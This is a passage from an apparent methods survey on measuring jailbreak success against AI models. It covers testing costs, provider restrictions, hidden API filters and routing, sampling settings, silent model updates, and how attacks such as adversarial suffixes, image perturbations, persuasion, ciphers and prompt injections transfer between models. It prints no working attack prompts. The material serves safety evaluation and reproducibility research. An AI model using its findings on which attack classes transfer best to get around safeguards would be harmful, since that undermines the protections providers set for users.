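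A jailbreak's success rate on the public version of a model doesn't directly show how often it would work on a version with looser safeguards that only vetted customers can use. Vetting reduces the danger from the looser version because fewer people can use it and the provider knows who they are. But it doesn't help if someone steals a customer's login details or a member of staff misuses them, and outside researchers generally can't measure how the model would respond in those cases.

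Larger access programmes don't fill this gap. Fellows in an OpenAI safety programme receive API credits but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic reserves its non-public models for a very small number of partners who test them before release. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a much bigger scheme, but that scheme is for mathematics and the sciences in general and doesn't offer the model weights and training data that researchers who study AI have asked for.

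### What a large comparison costs

Suppose a team has permission to test four proprietary models. It has 360 harmful requests and 1,500 attack variants, and it wants to try every variant on every request on each model. That requires 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million responses.

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In this example, the average prompt has 1,500 tokens and the average response 1,000, and all four models cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. These are round figures for illustration, not any one provider's prices.

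| Item | Tokens per response | Cost for 2.16 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 1,500 input | $12,960 |
| Models' responses | 1,000 output | $43,200 |
| **Total before judging** | | **$56,160** |
| One judge model at the same prices | 1,500 input, 100 output | $17,280 more |
| Hidden reasoning, if billed as output | 3,000 output | $129,600 more |

The expense in the last row can easily make up most of the budget. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and if a provider bills that text as output, 3,000 tokens of it cost three times as much as the response. A panel of five judges that read everything would add $86,400, more than the attacks cost. Repeating each attempt five times to see how reliably it works would raise the cost of the attacks alone to about $281,000.

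Each response in the basic design costs 2.6 cents, so Anthropic's $1,000 research grant would pay for about 38,000 responses, less than 2% of the study. It would cover roughly 107 of the 1,500 variants on a single model.

Running all 1,500 attack variants costs $14,040 per model. With a budget of that size, the team can run all of them on one model or 375 on each of four, unless it saves money by screening the variants in stages. Many researchers will reasonably choose to test one model thoroughly. Even that can cost too much, and Franco abandoned one attack campaign against Fable 5.1 for that reason.

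A refusal is cheaper than a full answer, so a robust model costs less to test with a fixed set of prompts. But it costs more to test with adaptive attacks, which keep sending new prompts until one succeeds or the budget for that request is spent. This makes it tempting to stop early on the hardest targets, where a longer search would be the most informative.

### Why providers restrict testing

The best argument for these restrictions is that a provider can't easily tell a tester from an attacker. Both send harmful requests in disguise, often in large numbers, and change the wording when the model refuses. *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI's post on how it prevents violence, lists attempts to circumvent safeguards alongside terrorism and weapons development. If OpenAI exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim.

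If a provider flags accounts by their rate of policy violations, it will tend to flag researchers before cautious attackers. Nearly every request in a jailbreak study violates the policy, while an attacker can hide a few harmful requests among ordinary ones.

Checking people's identity and purpose would help, but it takes staff time. Anthropic reports that it sometimes receives thousands of applications for research credits in a week, and it doesn't reply individually to applicants it turns down. Delegating the checks to universities, as Longpre and colleagues suggest, would relieve the provider of much of that work. But the provider would have to trust the universities' judgement, and a university would have to accept some responsibility if one of its researchers misused the access.

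There is also a case for keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret, because publishing a working attack makes it available to everyone. Anthropic doesn't explain why its bounty keeps jailbreaks confidential even after they are fixed, but one plausible reason is that an attack that no longer works on Claude might still work on another company's model. If so, the rule protects other providers' users. It also prevents anyone outside the programme from testing whether the attack transfers.

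OpenAI and Anthropic cite preventing misuse as a reason for keeping their model weights private, Axios reports, while researchers reply that limited access hampers independent evaluation and reproducibility. OpenAI's limits on using its outputs to train other models have a similar rationale, since a model trained that way could acquire the capabilities of OpenAI's models without their safeguards.

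These arguments justify checking who the testers are and delaying the release of dangerous details. They are much weaker against publishing an overall success rate, which helps an attacker little. Companies also have an interest in avoiding embarrassing results. Longpre and colleagues note that social media platforms' restrictions on researchers also reduced bad publicity, and fear that AI companies could restrict research in the same way.

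### How the barriers shape the evidence

Published studies overrepresent open-weight models relative to the models people use, because nobody can suspend access to a downloaded copy. Maple and colleagues left proprietary models for later partly because they were uncertain about providers' terms. Among proprietary models, cost leads researchers to test smaller and cheaper ones. If a model's prices are a tenth of those in the example, the full set of attacks costs about $1,400. But cheap models may also be less capable, and Zhu and colleagues found with ciphers that a less capable model can fail to follow an attack that a stronger one can follow.

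Permission depends partly on whom a researcher knows. A team with a contact at one provider can study that company's models in depth but may not have similar access to other providers' models, so some studies probably cover a single provider more because of access than scientific choice. A company's own employees have the best access, but they also have a stake in how the results look.

Terms of service and non-disclosure agreements could bias published success rates in either direction. If the providers that enforce their terms most strictly also have the strongest safeguards, researchers will tend to avoid the most robust systems, and the literature will make proprietary models look easier to jailbreak than they are. Non-disclosure agreements have the opposite effect, because they keep successful attacks on well-defended systems unpublished. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect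 is larger, and averaging more published studies would not remove the bias.

A paper can help readers judge how these obstacles affected the study by stating whether the provider authorised the tests, who paid for them, whether the provider could veto publication and whether any account was suspended or throttled during testing. It should also name the models the team wanted to test but couldn't, and give the reason for each, because leaving out a model that was too expensive creates a different kind of gap from losing access to one midway, after the attacks had begun to work.

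## What lies behind an API: safeguards, settings and changing versions

A team testing a proprietary model sends its prompts to the provider's servers, where software may add text to each prompt, screen it, choose which model answers and screen the answer. The resulting ASR describes this whole deployed system, with the settings the team used and on the days it ran the test.

### What can happen to a request

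Suppose a team sends one role-play prompt to a provider's API. The provider may first add hidden instructions before the prompt, such as how cautious the model should be. A screening program, often a smaller model, may then check the prompt and block it before it reaches the main model. If the prompt gets through, the main model writes an answer, often after intermediate reasoning, which a monitor may check. An output filter may then check the answer. If any of these checks finds a problem, the provider can return an error, a stock refusal or nothing. It can also send the request to a different model and return the answer from that one.

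Public sources confirm some of these layers for some products. Anthropic's system card shows that its consumer service uses hidden instructions, and Zhu and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts got past the company's deployed filter. Axios reported the hand-over from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 required answers that did not trigger moderation, so some form of moderation was running, but the condition doesn't show whether it checked the prompt, the answer or both.

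Hidden instructions can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of xAI's Grok on X received a version with altered instructions three times in 2025. People at xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

Even when a provider describes a safeguard, testers rarely learn whether it acted on a particular request. A monitor on the model's reasoning is especially hard to confirm from outside, because testers usually can't see the full reasoning or the monitor's output.

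### Why an outsider cannot tell which layer refused

Suppose two models from different providers are equally easy to jailbreak, and each writes 30 harmful answers to the same 100 role-play prompts. Provider A returns whatever its model writes, but Provider B has an output filter that replaces 24 of the 30 harmful answers with a stock refusal. The ASR is then 30% for A and 6% for B because of the filter alone.

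The team sees only that B returned 6 harmful answers and 94 refusals. At least three different systems could have produced that result:

| Inside provider B's system | Prompts stopped before the model | Harmful answers the model writes | Harmful answers stopped afterwards | Harmful answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 0 | 30 of 100 | 24 | 6 |
| Input filter | 80 | 6 of 20 | 0 | 6 |
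| More robust model, no filter | 0 | 6 of 100 | 0 | 6 |

In every row, 6% is the correct ASR for B's product, but if B has a filter, it is not the ASR for the model itself. If B sold the same model to vetted customers without the output filter, the ASR on that version would be 30% in the first row and still 6% in the last.

Filters also complicate tests of prompt transfer. If the team developed its prompts on model A, it would count the 24 answers that B's filter caught as failures to transfer, even though the prompts had worked on model B. Filters hinder adaptive attacks too, because a stock refusal provides less information for revising the next prompt than a refusal the model wrote.

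Some APIs mark blocked replies with a code, which helps researchers tell a filter's decisions from the model's. A filter may still have acted when there is no code, and some replies, such as the empty ones from Fable 5, have no text to examine.

### Settings that providers expose unequally

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

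$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that the first token determines whether the model refuses, that only two tokens are possible, and that at temperature 1 the model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. The chance that it complies falls to 1.2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 18.8% at 1.5. At temperature zero, the model always refuses. If the model would usually comply with a prompt, a lower temperature makes compliance more likely. A team that compares one model at temperature 0.5 with another at 1.5 could therefore find a large difference in ASR between equally robust models.

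Some models don't let users choose certain settings. In one of their tests for *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to drop unsupported settings for two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models. Even a setting that the API accepts may do nothing. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) classified 36 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) that served two open-weight models. On six of them, the requested temperature had no clear effect in a short probe.

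The reasoning level sets how much intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. More reasoning could help a model recognise a disguised request, but it could also help the model decode one, so the effect on attack success rate is hard to predict. The levels also aren't comparable across providers, since "low" at one company may mean more reasoning than "low" at another.

Differences in reasoning level can complicate a comparison between models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested how often five coding models invent the names of software packages. To save money, he ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning level and left the others at their defaults. GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of ordinary programming prompts, compared with 1.27% to 18.77% for the others. He didn't try other levels, so how much of this gap comes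 from the setting is unknown.

Customers can usually write their own system prompt through an API but not in a consumer app. If they leave it blank, the provider may still add a default. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public set of jailbreak tests, standardised both the system prompt and the sampling settings because changing either "can lead to highly variable results".

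Token probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each of several candidate tokens. An attack that uses them as feedback can run only where the API returns them. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them, including all the available xAI models and several from OpenAI. A team comparing models can leave such attacks out for fairness, but it may then underestimate the vulnerability of APIs that return these probabilities.

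### Aliases, silent updates and retired models

Besides dated snapshots, providers offer aliases, which are names that refer to whichever version the provider currently chooses. When Churilov ran his tests in April 2026, the APIs returned dated identifiers for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but undated ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An undated name may still refer to a fixed model, but readers can't tell from the name alone.

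The fifth model was available only through an alias, "deepseek-chat", because DeepSeek doesn't offer fixed versions in its public API. The alias nominally referred to DeepSeek V3.2 at the time, but data returned with responses from the same period listed a different model, deepseek-v4-flash. DeepSeek may have changed the model during the tests or shortly afterwards, so some of the results labelled V3.2 could have come from its successor.

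The model behind an API can change even when its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check sent a very short prompt, requested a single token and recorded the probabilities of that token and the leading alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training.

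The researchers found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints run by the hosting company Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. On 71 endpoints run by another host, Chutes, they found eleven, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at those rates, the chance of at least one on a given endpoint during a month-long jailbreak study is roughly 6% to 17%. The method can't show whether the host changed the model, the software or the hardware, and a small change may not affect refusals.

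Updates are a particular problem for jailbreak research because a provider that learns of a new attack may retrain the model or adjust a filter to stop it. Publishing a result can therefore make it impossible to reproduce. Using a model snapshot only partly prevents this, because the snapshot's identifier normally specifies the model but not the filters around it.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and a reference answer approved by experts, rather than change over time. Forty-seven people put 62 questions to each of ten models through the models' ordinary web interfaces, then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the reference, giving 29,140 ratings. On a scale from 0% for a perfect match to 100%, Claude deviated by 47.0% and Gemini by 49.4%, while the other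 eight models fell between 77.6% and 80.5%. The raters didn't see the models' names, but they had collected the answers themselves and may have recognised some of them.

The study compares ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, two deployed systems that both used GPT-5.2. It did not test jailbreaks, although ten of its questions concerned safety and ethics. The two systems scored nearly the same, at 80.4% and 79.9%, whereas Deng and colleagues had found an eleven-fold difference in jailbreak success between GPT-4 and Bing Chat. The results don't conflict, because safeguards have little effect on ordinary questions. Only 0.28% of the ratings were refusals.

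When a provider retires a proprietary model, outsiders can no longer test it. Anthropic must still offer Fable 5 for the rerun that could settle how much of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness came from a better attacker. Hosted versions of open-weight models disappear too, but anyone who kept the weights can still run the model. For example, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used endpoints that the company Anyscale withdrew in August 2024.

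### Different answers to identical requests

Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt often produces different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the server processes in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the answers can diverge completely. Prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer are probably affected most.

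The software that runs a model can also change its test scores. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five such programs against a standard reference program, repeating each test twelve times. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time. On the mathematics, science and coding tests, most combinations gave exactly the same score every time, but different programs gave different scores. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 78.5% of school mathematics problems correctly with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama.

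The same model's vulnerability on JailbreakBench varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the program. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but a difference this large could reverse a close ranking. A team that repeated its test on a single program would not notice the effect. Readers usually can't check for it either, because publications rarely name the software, as Pape and colleagues found when they examined 35,000 of them in machine learning.

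### One open-weight model on different hosts

Teams without suitable hardware often use open-weight models through hosting companies. A host may save money by quantising the weights, which means storing them as less precise numbers. It may also add instructions or change the sampling settings. Two hosts can therefore offer the same model under the same name and return different answers.

Gao and colleagues developed model equality testing to check for such differences. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the texts position by position. If texts from the same source match each other more closely than texts from different sources, the host is probably not running the model the way the trusted copy runs. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models failed this test. One endpoint's output differed from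 that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. These results are too old to use for judging today's hosts, but they show how large the differences can be.

A difference doesn't prove that a host is dishonest. Mei and colleagues, at TokenRhythm Technologies, studied 26 endpoints that they regarded as honest. One model's own developer ran one of these endpoints and appeared to apply a penalty that discourages repeated words. Without an allowance for such penalties, the researchers' test wrongly flagged this endpoint in 26.9% of simulated audits with short answers.

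Allowing for legitimate variation makes real substitutions harder to detect. Mei and colleagues simulated hosts that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests and short answers, adapted versions of model equality testing and of a newer method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected this. Mei and colleagues' own method caught the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and answer length. However, it almost always missed one close substitute when the answers were long. The comparison also comes from the company that developed this method.

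Other recent work also finds limits to these checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that small changes in temperature were undetectable, and that the chance of detecting lower precision depended on the model and the test prompt. Some checks, such as the Kimi Vendor Verifier listed in *Broken on Arrival* (2026), cover only one family of models.

Unofficial resellers of proprietary models are a greater risk. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. The term excludes gateways with documented routes to the provider, such as OpenRouter. The team tested 24 endpoints from three services by comparing their replies with those of known models. Eleven failed, including two sold as GPT-5 whose replies more closely resembled those of a small open-weight model.

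The same study shows that jailbreak results can differ between services even when the model is correctly identified. The method correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but one obfuscation attack produced an average harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's own API and only about 0.67 or 0.68 through the resellers. The cause is unknown. A researcher who tested the attack only through a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

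Even a perfectly accurate identity check can miss a second model if it uses only ordinary prompts. When a provider hands risky requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, harmless prompts may never trigger the hand-over. A team should therefore include some of its own harmful requests in the check, if its permission to test allows that.

### What to record

A study can't keep a copy of a proprietary system, but it can keep a detailed record of how the system behaved:

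| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The model name requested and the name returned with each response |
| Dates | The time of every request, not just the month of the study |
| Endpoint | The provider's API, cloud service or gateway; for open-weight models, also the host, numerical precision and software, if known |
| Settings | The values actually sent, the full system prompt, and any setting left at its default |
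| Raw responses | The complete text before judging, including empty replies and failed attempts |
| Block signals | Error codes, the stated reason a response ended, and any notice that another model answered |

Timestamps let a team separate the results from before and after a suspected update. To look for updates, the team can send the same small set of requests at the start, middle and end of the study. Some should be harmful, because a new filter might not affect harmless requests. If the team is testing several models, it should alternate between them so that it tests them all over the same period.

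Churilov's study shows why researchers should take the settings they report from the requests they sent, not from memory. In earlier versions of the paper, he partly attributed Claude Haiku 4.5's low error rate to extended reasoning. He later withdrew that explanation because his code had never turned the feature on.

He had also kept the raw responses, so when he adopted a stricter way of checking package names, he could apply it to 199,840 stored responses without querying the models again. Every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. A jailbreak team that kept its responses could likewise rescore them with a better judge, even after the provider had retired the model.

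Chao and colleagues also store the prompt, the judge's verdict, the number of queries and the token counts for each attack. To avoid spreading jailbreaks that work, a team can publish only the settings, times, block signals and verdicts, and share the prompts and responses with researchers who need to check them.

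## Testing transfer on open-weight models, and how far they can stand in for proprietary ones

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of testing through an API by using open-weight models. A team that downloads one can keep the same version indefinitely, choose every setting and send millions of prompts without risking its account. Much of the evidence about when jailbreaks transfer therefore comes from open-weight models, but it is hard to know how far that evidence applies to proprietary ones.

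### What researchers can do with open weights

Running a model locally makes very large experiments affordable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected about 2.07 million responses from 20 models, nearly as many as in the four-model comparison priced earlier at $56,160. The responses were shorter than in that comparison, at no more than 384 tokens each. The whole project took less than two weeks on one server with eight graphics processors.

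Researchers can also study an open-weight model's internal representations. As the model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers and compare them between models, or between jailbreak prompts that succeed and ones that fail. This isn't possible through a proprietary model's API, which returns only text and, at best, a few token probabilities.

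With open weights, researchers can build models to suit an experiment. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 models that accept both images and text, including 18 new ones that they released. Some of the models had started from identical weights and differed in only one aspect of their later training, so any difference in transfer had few possible causes. Researchers outside Anthropic and Google could not run that experiment on Claude or Gemini.

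Experiments are easier to repeat exactly with open weights, but the software that runs the model has to stay the same, as Pape and colleagues' results show, and so does the judge. Angell and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as their judge, and Schaeffer and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Once a provider retires such a judge, other teams can rerun the attacks but can't reproduce the scoring.

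### How well one model predicts another

Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They ran every prompt ten times on each of 20 models from three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

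From the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, they calculated two figures for each prompt on each model:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. The main analysis counted a prompt as successful on the target if its highest score reached 0.5, so this prompt would count even though it usually fails. Most prompts received similar scores every time, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

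To measure how similar two models are, the team ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each of them. It recorded the internal representation of each instruction's last token about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers, and then found the 100 other instructions with the closest representations. These are the instruction's nearest neighbours. Two models are similar if they give the same instructions the same neighbours:

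$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Here $G_A$ is model A's nearest-neighbour graph, the set of all links from instructions to their neighbours, and $G_B$ is the same for model B. Suppose the two models share 40 of each instruction's 100 neighbours. For each instruction, each model then has 60 neighbours the other lacks, which makes 160 different neighbours in all, and the similarity is 40/160 = 0.25. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours. They used harmless instructions to keep the measure independent of how each model handles sensitive requests.

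Last, Angell and colleagues tested whether a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed there, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one. Twenty models make 380 pairs of source and target, but they averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which left 190 distinct values.

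No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Among less similar pairs, one model's weaknesses sometimes predicted the other's well and sometimes poorly. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for good prediction, but it isn't necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a sign that it strengthens with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

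AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when almost nothing works on the target. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts and 10 succeed on the target. If those 10 are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1, but the success rate on the target is 1%. On a different target, 600 of the prompts might succeed regardless of their strength on the source, giving an AUROC of 0.5 and a success rate of 60%. The source model is an excellent guide to which prompts to try on the first target, but the second target is far easier to jailbreak.

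A high AUROC could also arise because some of the 33 strategies work against nearly every model, or because some of the 313 requests are mild enough for most models to answer. Neither explanation requires weaknesses specific to the two models. The prompts in this part of the study also came from an existing benchmark and weren't fitted to the source model. A prompt optimised closely on one model might transfer less well.

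Angell and colleagues also made three pairs of models more similar by training one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks then transferred better, so similarity probably helps cause transfer.

### Where transfer fails

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised nonsensical suffixes on open-weight models and reported that adding them to harmful requests also worked on other models. This result led to a belief that such suffixes transfer universally.

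Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer to other models, using 13 open-weight models. They optimised new suffixes on the groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had found most effective, repeating each optimisation three times. They measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate above the baseline for the same requests. Some suffixes transferred to some models, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling.

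These three resistant models had all been trained with preference optimisation, a group of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning were much easier to break. Some of them had looked safe before they were attacked, including one that gave harmful answers to an average of only 2.1% of plain requests across five benchmarks. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a stand-in model resists attack.

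Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, partly because the attack barely worked on its source model. Suffixes optimised on the larger model raised its ASR by an average of only four percentage points. An attack that fails on its source model provides little evidence about whether a successful one would transfer. Meade and colleagues claim only that this method doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none can exist.

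They also reproduced the earlier transfer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have patched the models against such suffixes, and they didn't know what filters or system prompts it used.

Attacks that use images have transferred even less. Schaeffer and colleagues adjusted images until a model gave harmful answers to the requests that accompanied them. This worked on every model they attacked directly, but the images had little or no effect on other models, including those with the same language model or image-processing component as the attacked model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

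The images transferred only between models that were nearly copies of each other. Among four models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data, an image optimised on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Further training weakened the effect. When the same model had made three passes through its training data instead of one, the image's score fell to about 40%, not far above the baseline of 30%. Changing from one training stage to two removed the effect. Attacking eight close relatives of a target at once usually worked almost as well as attacking the target directly, but few researchers are likely to have eight close relatives of a proprietary model.

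A more recent image attack, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), shows why a transfer test needs a baseline. The researchers optimised images on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and tried them on two proprietary models. The ASR was 26% on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 24% and 30% with no attack. Without that baseline, the results might look like moderate transfer. The researchers attribute the failure to the difference in size between the source and the targets, and note that they lacked the resources to optimise images on a much larger model. The providers' filters could also have contributed.

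*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* illustrates that transfer within a model family can differ greatly from transfer to other providers. The study tested prompt injections, not jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence for jailbreak transfer. The team optimised injections on a small Qwen model, selected cases in which they had worked at least once, and tried the same text on seven other models. Some injections targeted a single task, and others were meant to work across many.

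| Model | ASR, single-task injections | ASR, multi-task injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

The two standard Qwen models kept roughly 25% to 36%, even though the larger has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model. Size alone therefore can't explain the near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude. Different training data, different safety training and the providers' filters are all possible explanations.

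The low figures for GPT-5 also apply only to reused text. In the same study, a tree search run directly against GPT-5 succeeded in about 5% of attempts. For 30% of the task combinations, the multi-task version succeeded in at least one of four independent runs. The comparison isn't exact, because a different attack produced the reused text.

*JailBound* (2026) found a similar order of targets for text jailbreaks developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The jailbreaks transferred best to several open-weight families, less well to Gemini, and worst to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Among the open-weight models, though, a target's family did not reliably predict transfer. The average success rate ranged from 35.5% to 56.5% on five other Qwen2.5 models and from 24.0% to 50.2% on four Llama models. These ranges overlap so much that the target's own robustness must matter as well as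 its relationship to the source model.

In the same study, the most aggressively optimised prompts transferred less often than prompts selected in another way. The study suggests that these prompts may fit the source model too closely, so stronger attacks may not always transfer better.

### Why the direction of transfer matters

Attacks can transfer much more successfully from model A to model B than from B to A. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that is easier to jailbreak. Suffixes optimised on Llama worked fairly often on Qwen, but those optimised on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama.

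Their internal measurements suggest a reason. Earlier research had identified a "refusal direction" in many models, which is the difference between a model's average representation of harmful prompts and its average representation of harmless ones:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

A prompt whose representation points strongly in this direction tends to produce a refusal. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves a request away from it:

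$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}} \cdot v - a_{\text{request+suffix}} \cdot v$$

They optimised 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and tested each suffix on requests it had not been optimised for. On all four models, suffixes with a greater push were more likely to work. With the other measurements at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between two requests made little difference.

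A suffix that overcomes strong refusal training may also work on a model with weaker training, while a suffix optimised on the weaker model may not be strong enough for the more resistant one. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the comparison involves one pair of small models that differ in much besides their resistance. Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes optimised on resistant models often failed on other models. Optimising on a resistant model probably helps only if the attack first succeeds on that model.

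Xu, Hu and colleagues report more evidence of this asymmetry in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), their 2026 survey of jailbreak robustness. They developed prompts on four source models and tried them on three open-weight targets. For each attack they calculated a transfer ratio, the ASR on the target divided by the ASR on the source. Three of the 13 attacks had an average ratio above 1, so they seemed to work better on the targets than on the source models. The suggested explanation is that prompts written against a well-defended model can fail there but still succeed on a weaker one.

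These ratios need care because a very low ASR on a source model can produce a high ratio even when the attack has only modest success elsewhere. The attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, succeeded on only 11.4% of requests after transfer. Its ASR was just 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four sources, but averaged 26.1% across all four. Dividing 11.4% by 26.1% gives a ratio of 0.44, and the same calculation brings the other two attacks below 1 as well, to 0.73 and 0.52. The asymmetry may be real, but it comes largely from source models on which the attacks rarely worked, and it doesn't mean that these attacks generally improve when they transfer.

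Xu and colleagues calculated the transfer rate over all prompts developed on the source model, including those that failed there, whereas the agent study included only cases with some success on the source. If 10 of 100 prompts work on the source and 30 work on the target, including 8 of the 10 that worked on the source, the transfer rate is 30% by the first method and 80% by the second. A study therefore has to state which prompts it counted.

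### Differences between classes of attack

Xu and colleagues' results also show how strongly transfer depends on the kind of attack. Each rate below is an average over several pairs of source and target models.

| Class of attack | Attacks tested | ASR after transfer | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation using token probabilities or other internal signals | 1 | 43.4% | 0.46 |
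| Conversation over several turns | 1 | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| Prompts written and revised by another language model | 2 | 28.4% and 30.0% | 1.34 and 0.65 |
| Human-designed strategies, such as persuasion or a harmless-looking task | 4 | 11.4% to 35.8% | 0.42 to 2.62 |
| Small edits to the text, such as reordering | 2 | 4.1% and 22.9% | 0.42 and 1.32 |
| Weak spots in how a model handles ciphers or other languages | 2 | 3.7% and 19.2% | 0.14 and 0.95 |
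| Variations on a fixed template | 1 | 7.8% | 0.31 |

Ciphers transferred worst. One reason may be that the targets were fairly small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often can't decode complex ciphers. Persuasion kept about 90% of its effectiveness on average and had one of the highest success rates after transfer. It uses ordinary language, which any chat model can follow, so it depends less on the target's abilities.

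The classes are only a rough guide, because the four human-designed strategies differ from each other by more than 24 percentage points and three of the seven classes contain only one attack each. The optimisation attack's first-place ranking is surprising but doesn't directly conflict with Meade and colleagues' results, in which optimised suffixes transferred poorly. This attack combines optimised text with a readable prompt, and Xu and colleagues used newer models and a different judge.

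All three targets were small or medium-sized open-weight models, so the table supports comparisons of how these attacks transfer to models of that kind. Applying it to proprietary models such as Claude or GPT requires further evidence.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

The case for using open-weight models as stand-ins is that companies train language models in broadly similar ways to continue text and follow instructions, so an attack that exploits these behaviors should work on many models. Xu and colleagues make a version of this argument, attributing transfer to tendencies shared across models.

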